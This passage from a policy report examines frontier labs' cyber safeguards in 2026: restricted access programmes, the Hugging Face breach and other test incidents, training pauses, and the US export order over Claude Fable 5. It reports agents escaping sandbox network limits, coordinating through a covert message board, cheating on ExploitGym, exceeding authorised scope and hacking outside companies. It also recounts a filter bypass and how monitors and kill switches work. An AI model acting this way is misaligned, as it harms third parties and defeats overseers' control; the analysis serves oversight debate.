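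Customers' own security is another weak point. Anthropic can enforce some conditions automatically and keeps a workspace inactive until its settings comply. It asks the organisation to attest to others, such as background checks and controls on outgoing traffic. In-house test teams must also submit outside evidence of their company's security programme, such as an independent audit report. A small testing firm doesn't have to, although it may hold details of dozens of clients' weaknesses. If a criminal breaks into that firm and copies an exploit Claude wrote for it, Anthropic can't undo the damage with its filters or by closing the account.

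Both labs forbid customers to pass on their access. OpenAI bans resale and any use of Daybreak to serve outside customers, unless a company joins a separate partner programme. That programme lets approved security companies such as Cisco and Cloudflare build OpenAI's cyber capabilities into their products, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Anthropic permits some defensive products but doesn't yet accept applications for any that let customers prompt the model. Those products are the riskiest because a verified company would be sending requests from people Anthropic hadn't checked.

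Even when the user is honest, a model asked to attack something may go beyond the authorised targets on its own, as the summer's break-ins showed. Verifying the user does not prevent this, and a more permissive model may make it worse. OpenAI's programme makes the user responsible for staying within the authorised targets. OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to run security work in isolated environments and to have an automatic reviewer check risky actions before the model takes them. According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation of the Hugging Face incident.

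### Are the labs picking winners?

A week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised to use clear, objective criteria and automate the checks over time. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 organisations that had joined its programme. Eight of the 17 were banks or investment firms, and five of the 17 were also Glasswing launch partners. All the organisations on both lists are headquartered in the United States.

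The list was only a small part of a programme with thousands of members, and OpenAI gave smaller security companies some help through grants. Even so, two companies on both lists, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and for six months their competitors could not get a Mythos model through Anthropic's public verification programme. That head start could win them customers, whether or not Anthropic intended this.

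The best defence of Anthropic's choice is that if Apple or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw before attackers learn of it, everyone who installs the update benefits. A lab with a dangerous model and little time would do well to start with the organisations whose software the most people use. This is a strong argument for including the makers of operating systems and browsers, but a weaker one for including a bank, whose repairs mostly protect its own customers, or security vendors, who can sell what they learn.

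It is also an argument for a short head start, because the longer the lab keeps the list closed, the more likely other defenders are to face attackers with comparable models. The Vanguard USA reports that some researchers already say the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Their complaint is stronger for exploit development, where Blue made almost no difference in OpenAI's August test, than for everyday work such as analysing malware, which Blue is meant to support.

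Funding can widen access, and OpenAI now offers defenders $1 billion in credits, according to its *Daybreak* page. Smaller organisations may also benefit from products that approved security companies build on the models. But this gives those companies another advantage, since their customers would depend on them for capabilities they couldn't get directly.

Organisations outside the United States face more uncertainty about getting and keeping access. A European grid operator that wanted Specialized Access for its test team would have to accept a review involving a foreign government. Approved organisations can also lose access, as foreign users of Claude Fable 5 did under a US export order. Anthropic presents its cyber work partly as a way to keep the United States and its allies ahead in AI, which may not reassure a hospital in a non-allied country.

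Published rules make favouritism harder. Anthropic's Red Team Access does fairly well at publishing its rules, because firms can see in advance what evidence counts and how long a decision should take. But meeting the listed conditions doesn't guarantee approval, and Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI promises objective criteria but also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a famous company can demonstrate more easily than a rural water utility can.

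When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and public organisations might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects of this kind. If that body also decided who got access to the models, it would still have to reject some applicants, but it would not be selling the models itself.

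## Do labs keep to their own limits?

Filters and access checks apply to customers, and labs often turn them off when they train or test models themselves. This is reasonable for capability tests, because testers learn little about a model's ability to attack if it refuses to try. But a lab can still monitor the model and keep it off the internet while it attacks a practice target. In July 2026 OpenAI failed to do either, and its models broke into another company's systems.

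### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks in which a model must turn a software flaw into a working attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many copies of its models, called agents, worked on the tasks in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and offline. An unreleased research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, caused most of the damage.

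The first warning signs appeared in May, while OpenAI was training several research models. Agents found ways around the network restrictions and began using a shared software service as a message board to communicate with each other. One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who later had to respond didn't know about the message board or what it meant. On 4 July the agents used the service so heavily that it went down. OpenAI's security team closed the weaknesses it knew about, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had internet access and a new message board.

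Many of the agents were stuck. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. The agents looked for answers online, first in an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, then at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. METR, which investigated the breach independently, estimated that about 700 agents joined the attack.

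Most agents had already got a correct answer by cheating. But some had read online that the test also checked whether a model had used the intended method, and many kept attacking for that reason. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging system. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the intruder tampered with the public models and datasets users download. Such tampering could have spread the harm much further. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, adds that the models hacked four other services, which OpenAI had not named by mid-August. The agents also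 gained full administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came three days later, and connecting the agents to the break-in took another day.

OpenAI reported several failures, including running the test without the protections around its public products. It later found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could make a model more than a hundred times less likely to try to compromise the surrounding systems. That reduction alone would not have been enough. With its usual safeguards off, Sol made such attempts in 56% of OpenAI's later trap tests. A hundredfold drop would still leave about one attempt in every 180 runs, and a lab may do thousands of runs.

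The monitors that read a model's written reasoning were also off. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The monitors it had at the time would probably have done somewhat worse, because OpenAI improved them after the breach using what it learned. Still, the estimate suggests that leaving the monitors off mattered more than any limit of the technology.

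It is unclear whether OpenAI broke its own framework. For a model rated High, the framework requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before "large-scale internal deployment", but it doesn't specify whether a test with hundreds of agents counts. If such a test counts, OpenAI didn't meet the requirement. Otherwise, the framework had a gap in an area OpenAI had already identified as risky. OpenAI warned in the 2025 text that a model able to get past sandboxes or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk.

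### Incidents in other labs' tests

Anthropic's tests, like OpenAI's, reached real companies. Anthropic examined more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real businesses, according to InfoCom, a Greek technology news site. A testing partner's environment had stayed connected to the internet by mistake. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of software for the Python programming language, and the package reached 15 systems before it was removed. Two of the companies learned of the break-ins from Anthropic. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September.

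The PyPI case involved no outside user at all, so Anthropic's vetting of Mythos 5's users could not have prevented it.

In August Meta confirmed that its model Muse Spark had breached another company after a similar mistake in a test. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got past the restrictions of a sandbox based on testing software from the UK's AISI and copied test answers from the code-sharing site GitHub. AISI found 19 instances in which Anthropic's Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. ITPro reports that the admissions after the Hugging Face breach also included the hacking of an Australian government website. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

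These cases need different fixes. OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that OpenAI believed it had closed, so preventing a repeat requires stronger isolation and someone watching the agents. In the Anthropic and Meta cases, carefully checking the network settings before the test might have been enough. An open letter with 499 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposes a remedy for both kinds of failure. It calls on anyone who develops or tests models with these cyber skills to disconnect them from the internet by default, at least at first.

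### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

OpenAI interrupted its own work several times between July and October. The table lists the main interruptions in order. Several rows involve reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which OpenAI's agents had first learned to get around their restrictions.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | Why | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reach the internet | The Hugging Face breach | Runs resumed one by one as OpenAI judged them safe |
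| From 7 August | Work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | Possible Critical cyber capability | Work resumed as it moved to better-protected systems |
| Two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Both of the above | Smaller-scale training resumed first |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Both of the above | OpenAI restarted it under new requirements |
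| 11 days from late September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training had reached the internet | Training resumed without internet access |
| October | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | OpenAI shelved that release |

Forlini describes the August pause as the first time OpenAI had stopped any part of AI development over safety concerns. But smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause, and OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after first announcing that it might be Critical.

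OpenAI reported that the stops caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Forlini that the computing power for investigating the hack alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the delays, which may have been more expensive for a company racing its competitors. In December, OpenAI said it had chosen to pause despite the competitive disadvantage and without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

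The work on Astra that continued had to meet stricter conditions. OpenAI required the tightest security for any research involving Astra or specialised cyber models, and moved safety research to the new systems first. It also put a monitor in the public version that checks the model's reasoning and actions for anything unauthorised. If the monitor stops a task in ChatGPT, the user may have to review the next step before the model continues. OpenAI explained before the launch that the task ends for developers who connect their own programs to the model.

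The September incident shows that OpenAI had restarted too early in at least one respect. On 28 August it resumed its largest run, saying that the new safety and security requirements were in place. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, drawing on OpenAI's later disclosure, recounts that on 20 September a model in training used a misconfigured network setting to get limited internet access. The model contacted an outside chatbot, which was far less harmful than the July break-in. OpenAI also reacted much faster, halting its top models within days. After the first unauthorised internet access in May, it had taken almost eight weeks to recognise the problem.

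OpenAI then had AI agents attack its own training systems. It had kept a few network connections after July for services such as logging and authentication. The agents got some form of internet access by exploiting weaknesses in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard. OpenAI patched the flaws, reported them to the software's makers, and decided in October to train its most advanced models with no internet access until it has adequate safeguards.

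OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint than the training pauses, because outsiders could see that the expected product did not arrive. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) gives the model's tendency to exceed its authorised scope as the reason. The delay was short, and by early December OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved AISI's Zero Energy test. But OpenAI had objected only to the earlier model's tendency to exceed its scope, not to its level of skill.

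### Safeguards from training to release

In November OpenAI set out its safeguards for three stages: research, use by its own employees, and release. They include a safety review before each move to the next stage.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation. Training runs have no live connection to the internet, and the work stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached it anyway, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff can also stop a research job by hand, and a system called Control Room then cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds of the instruction. OpenAI built this system into the computers that run the models, so it works even if a research team hasn't added its own off switch.

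For other kinds of misbehaviour, someone still has to notice the problem and order a stop. In August OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and its teams had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If those targets still apply, a stop could take about an hour. That would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took about three days to get from the internet into Hugging Face's servers. It leaves less time to spare with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, whose fastest run through AISI's network took a little over five hours.

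Isolation ends when employees start using a model. They can give it wider internet access and connect it to the company's messages, code and internal systems, so OpenAI depends more on the model's training and on real-time monitoring. Astra's greater skill at getting past monitors could matter most at this stage. IT之家 reports that OpenAI also keeps a process for the safety cases it called for in September, and accepts that this slows releases.

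### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from 31 August 2026. The halt covers the kind of test in which Claude had broken into real companies, but it also means Anthropic learns less about what its models can do while the evaluations are off.

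Later in the year, Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. It said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's December report. The delay may still have made Anthropic's work safer, but it is weak evidence that the company will stop when something goes wrong.

### Did OpenAI follow its rule for Critical models?

OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards the model needs. In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* that the company would slow Astra's development, as its framework required. OpenAI paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new security rules.

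Taken literally, "halt" would have meant stopping all of it. OpenAI can answer that on 7 August it had only failed to rule out Critical capability. For a model that is only expected to reach that level, the framework requires extra safeguards during development, and OpenAI added them. It formally rated Astra Critical on 1 September, after describing the safeguards it considered necessary. So it probably kept to the wording of the rule, though partly because of that timing.

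OpenAI did less well on a softer commitment. In April 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, with Astra already suspected of reaching that level, it was still promising to "evolve" the framework. It seems to have released Astra on 3 September without publishing the update, and at the end of that month it was still working out how to codify its new practices. OpenAI didn't strictly break its word, because it had only said that it expected to make the update. But the update would have given outsiders a written standard for Critical safeguards to check the release against.

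### Rules that the labs loosened

Anthropic made the clearest retreat. In February 2026 it introduced a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy without the earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

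The case for this change is that a lab may achieve little by stopping alone. If its rivals carry on, equally dangerous models arrive at about the same time, and the more cautious lab has less influence over how the industry handles them. This argument is strongest when several labs have similar capabilities and none will wait.

Unfortunately, a pledge to pause is also most useful in that situation. Suppose two labs are level and both have adopted Anthropic's new condition. Neither has a significant lead, so neither has to pause, even if both would prefer to. Under the old pledge, at least one of them would have had to stop and could have asked the other to do the same. Anthropic changed the rule openly and didn't violate one still in force. But anyone who relied on the old promise can no longer do so, and Anthropic didn't make the change because safeguards had improved.

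Anthropic has since acted more carefully than one might expect from the new condition. Six weeks after the change, it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, and Axios' *OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026) describes Anthropic as the first AI company to limit a new model in this way. It also halted evaluations in the summer. The people who made these choices deserve credit, but they could choose differently next time.

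OpenAI's framework already allowed for looser limits through a clause that lets the company adjust its safeguards after a rival's careless release. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. In May 2026, OpenAI wrote that the framework remained the foundation of its approach. OpenAI didn't cite the clause in its August and September announcements about Astra, so the release doesn't appear to have depended on it.

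OpenAI would have to announce any such adjustment, but a careless release by a rival could make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient in an ordinary review, without any formal adjustment. Under the framework, when OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are good enough for release, one factor it considers is the risk that already exists because of other companies' models and the safeguards on them. Outsiders see only a summary of the safeguards report, so they couldn't easily tell how much a rival's model had influenced the decision.

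Better safeguards are a legitimate reason to release something a lab has held back, and there is reasonable evidence that Claude Fable 5 had them. Its release can look like another retreat, because Anthropic began selling it to the public about nine weeks after withholding Mythos Preview, a model of the same class. But Fable 5 came with much stricter filters, and Anthropic's automated attacker succeeded against it in 5.4% of cases, about a tenth of the rate for an earlier model.

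When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, it did not state how well a filter would have to block the model's attacking skills, so outsiders have no earlier requirement to compare Fable 5's results with. They have to rely on Anthropic's judgement that 5.4% was low enough, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in selling the model.

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers consider the programme OpenAI announced in November far more limited than that.

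### How companies kept earlier commitments

In 2023, before any model posed these cyber risks, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models for dangers and to protect the weights of unreleased ones. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half.

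The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero. This matters for cyber restrictions because filters and access rules stop working once someone steals the weights. However, the study graded what companies disclosed, so one with excellent security that published nothing about it would have scored zero. Some secrecy is sensible when the details could help a thief. The low scores are better evidence that outsiders couldn't check whether the companies had kept their promise than that the companies had broken it.

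The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to check because they required companies to publish something. The sixteen original signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. Shortly before the deadline, OpenAI pointed to its existing framework in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). Stelling and colleagues later found only twelve companies with published frameworks, so at least four of the original sixteen had not kept even this part of the agreement. Publishing a framework met the requirement whether or not the framework contained strict limits.

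## What happened when the US government stepped in over Claude Fable 5?

Companies that sign voluntary commitments mostly judge for themselves whether their safeguards are good enough. In June 2026 the US government overruled one of those judgements. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the government ordered the company to keep both models from all foreign nationals, and by that night nobody could use either. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

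### From Amazon's tests to the order

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies it with computing power. That week its researchers were testing Fable 5's filters on open-source programs with publicly known flaws, and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Katie Moussouris, who read their paper, describes the tests in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

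Amazon reported the bypass to Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, according to Herrera and Nolan. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because AI-assisted attacks could threaten the financial system. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber skills of every lab's frontier models. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

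Some officials already distrusted Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan, drawing partly on the Washington Post, report that the government had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Press reports identified it as SK Telecom, which denied any such ties. According to a source close to Anthropic, the lab quickly cut off a global telecoms firm when the government asked. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

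Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a source who said officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this in the talks about Fable 5. If the source is right, a better filter on Fable 5 would have addressed only part of the government's concern.

Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court. It had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the government had responded by labelling it a supply chain risk. David Sacks, a presidential adviser who had previously run White House AI policy, denied that this dispute influenced the order. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic.

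### Why an order about foreigners shut out everyone

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. He required the company to get a licence before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, and warned of civil and criminal penalties. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". This rule doesn't apply to US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

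American users could therefore have kept their access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were American. Since the order took effect immediately, the company could be sure of complying only by shutting everyone out, which it did by about 10 p.m. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that such controls could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

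Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department used an "is informed" notice, which lets the department confidentially tell a single company that it now needs a licence. The department had used such notices to block sales of advanced chips to China. In Anthropic's case, the department cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners from all countries.

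It is also unclear whether using a hosted model counts as an export, since the weights stay on the lab's servers. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it wrote that merely being able to access a technology doesn't count as a release of it. It could counter that people can copy a model's skills by training another model on its answers, which Anthropic has often warned about. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because deemed-export rules exempt compiled programs, even though a skilled person can reverse-engineer their source code.

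Rozenshtein considers the legal authority plausible, but notes that the House of Representatives thought it necessary in January to pass a bill extending export law to remote access. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the order a week later.

### Two accounts of the bypass

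Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Another official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

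In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The company said it had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that applying the same standard for recalls to everyone would stop nearly all new releases of frontier models.

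The accounts also differ on how much warning Anthropic got. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to get the company to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not explain the threat. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without a public record of the calls. Anthropic evidently didn't meet the deadline, since users still had access that evening.

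Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed Amazon's report with Amazon and the government, and ran tests that provide the best evidence about the bypass. It found that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Anthropic model tested, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration.

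These are Anthropic's own tests, and it published no success rates or numbers of attempts. It also had a commercial interest in the findings, because it wanted to put its product back on sale. Moussouris agrees with Anthropic that the work was routine defence. Anthropic had asked her to read the paper, but in a report in The Atlantic, quoted by Willison (2026), she says the company was not paying her.

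Even if the results are right, they show only that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new, not how far the same approach would get with harder targets, where the model behind Fable 5 is much more capable than Haiku. A tester could find out by trying the bypass on flaws that only Mythos 5 can exploit. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he says that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel and have it find every security bug, and that Amazon didn't claim otherwise.

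Officials had some reason to see the exploit code as a failure of the filter, because Anthropic lists exploit writing among the tasks Fable 5 should refuse. Anthropic nonetheless describes the behaviour as a borderline case within its safety margin, which covers requests that are probably harmless. Its statement on 12 June mentioned only finding and fixing flaws, while its account on 30 June included the exploit.

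### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had ended without a deal. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Two days later, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a shared way to judge how dangerous a jailbreak is.

Mythos 5 came back first, on 26 June, although it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use it (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The permission covered a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, the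 organisations were US ones that run and defend critical infrastructure. In effect, the government had replaced its nationality rule with a form of tiered access based more on a person's employer than on their nationality.

The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a retrained classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but also raises more false alarms in ordinary coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers one technique Anthropic knew about when it trained the classifier, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would handle a new one.

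According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated both the old and the new filters as very strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had forced the shutdown, so it is hard to tell what the new classifier had to achieve before the department would lift the order.

As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to have its staff work alongside the testers. It also promised to tell officials promptly about serious jailbreaks, let them test the fixes, share its reports on misuse before publication, and provide computing power for government research. It didn't say how long the testers would get or offer them a veto over a release.

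Earlier access might not have prevented the clash. Anthropic says the US government helped test Fable 5's filters in the weeks before launch, and a source close to the company told Axios that officials had known the release date and not objected. But the two sides had no agreed way to judge a bypass found after release. Anthropic has since proposed a jailbreak severity scale for this purpose, though the government would still have to accept the ratings.

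### Security professionals and allies

Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order. It had just over 40 signatures on Sunday 14 June and nearly 150 by Tuesday, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories included security executives from Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. They argued that the order took the best models away from defenders while attackers could still use Chinese open-weight models that were only months behind.

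SC Media also reports that some in the profession criticised the letter. Davi Ottenheimer, who opposed the order too, accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier called a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded a security start-up, noted that most defenders had no access to Mythos. They could use Fable 5, but its filters already sent much of their security work to Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout. The shutdown therefore probably harmed defence most at the roughly 200 organisations in Project Glasswing.

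The order interrupted work that those organisations were trying to finish before attackers had similar tools, as Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, pointed out in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). An anonymous lawyer quoted in the same article feared a longer-lasting effect, because a lab that expects officials to punish it over disputed test results has less reason to cooperate voluntarily. Anthropic did promise more cooperation, but it was negotiating to get its best models back.

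After the models returned, Moussouris predicted in a second post for Luta Security that other American labs would over-block too, so that the government would not single them out. In September, however, Anthropic relaxed its own blocking and let anyone use Fable 5.1 to search source code for flaws.

Abroad, the order strengthened the case for depending less on American technology by giving US allies a concrete example of the risk. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister who is running for president, warned that a country relying on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". The British MP Al Carns complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting. Neither spoke for a government, and the European Commission and Canada had both published plans for more technological independence before the order. Anthropic already barred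 users in China, so outside the United States the order mainly affected customers in friendly countries. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) points out that the administration had a programme to sell American AI to those same countries.

### What should the government have asked of the filter?

The government got the models offline about a day after Jassy's call, but took 18 days to lift the order completely. It could take them offline that quickly only because Anthropic hosts them. That speed could have been very valuable if someone had posted a universal jailbreak online. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out a similar case for the order, in which a cautious government stops the export first and judges the technical merits later.

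That approach works only if the review is quick and the company knows what it has to prove. Four members of the House asked Lutnick for this information in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Their twelve questions included whether the department had tested other models to the same standard, whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade the department to lift the order. A fair process would have answered these questions in the order or within days of it. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and Amodei had argued for such a power only days earlier. He wanted it to be based on outside assessments and to include protection against political favouritism.

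The demand for a filter that nobody can bypass was unreasonable, because no lab has one. AISI had broken the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that spring, and that model stayed on sale. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. This has some logic, since a weak filter matters more on a more dangerous model. Anthropic had itself called Mythos too dangerous for the public, then sold the same class of model with a filter. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) argues that the company therefore bears some responsibility for the government's overreaction.

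But if the danger comes from Mythos-level skills, the government should have asked whether the bypass gave users access to any of them. CAISI could have checked by using the bypass on Fable 5 and testing it on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and Opus 4.8 can't. If Fable 5 had solved a substantial share, the government would have had good grounds for a recall. If it had solved almost none, Anthropic could have repaired the filter while the model stayed online.

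This case is a weak basis for predicting how officials would treat another lab, because the Pentagon dispute and suspicions about China may have influenced them as much as the filter did. It is also unclear whether the shutdown prevented an attack. Anthropic said on the day of the order that it knew of no jailbreak of Fable 5 that had led to harm, but the model had been public for only three days.

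## How do self-imposed limits compare with regulation?

The US Commerce Department forced Claude Fable 5 offline without publishing any standard that the model had failed. Most frontier AI law instead requires each large lab to write, publish and follow its own safety framework, so the framework a lab adopted voluntarily is often also the one it must legally follow.

The table compares a purely voluntary framework with two laws, California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act. Labs can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a more detailed code of practice.

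| | Voluntary framework | SB 53 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who draws the line | The lab | The lab, using the law's definition of a catastrophe | The lab, for risks that the code lists |
| Who checks | The lab and anyone it invites | The state's attorney general | The EU's AI Office |
| Cost of a breach | Lost trust, staff or customers | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
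| Speed of change | Days | Days for the framework, though the lab must publish and justify major changes; much longer for the law | Days for the framework, which the lab must share with the AI Office; years for the Act |
| Developers covered | One | Those with yearly revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Those offering the most capable general-purpose models in the EU, presumed to be any trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations |
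| Where to appeal | The lab | The courts | The EU's Court of Justice |

Under regulation, developers can appeal to a court, but a security researcher whose application for looser filters is rejected can still appeal only to the lab that rejected it.

### Why labs might do it better

A lab learns what its model can do before any official does. OpenAI announced tighter security the day after its tests suggested that GPT-6 Astra might have Critical cyber skills. Legislators could not have written a rule for Astra, because they didn't know what it could do. Labs can also quickly loosen a rule that turns out to be too strict, as Anthropic did with its biology filters in August. If a legislature had written the original filters into law, researchers might have waited a year for the same change.

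California's SB 813 shows how slowly a state can act even after it has agreed on what to do. The law provides for independent organisations to test AI models, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reports that the governor approved it on 9 September 2026. But the state has until 1 January 2028 to certify these organisations, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. If progress continues at the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, models will by then handle cyber tasks about ten times as long as they could when the law was approved.

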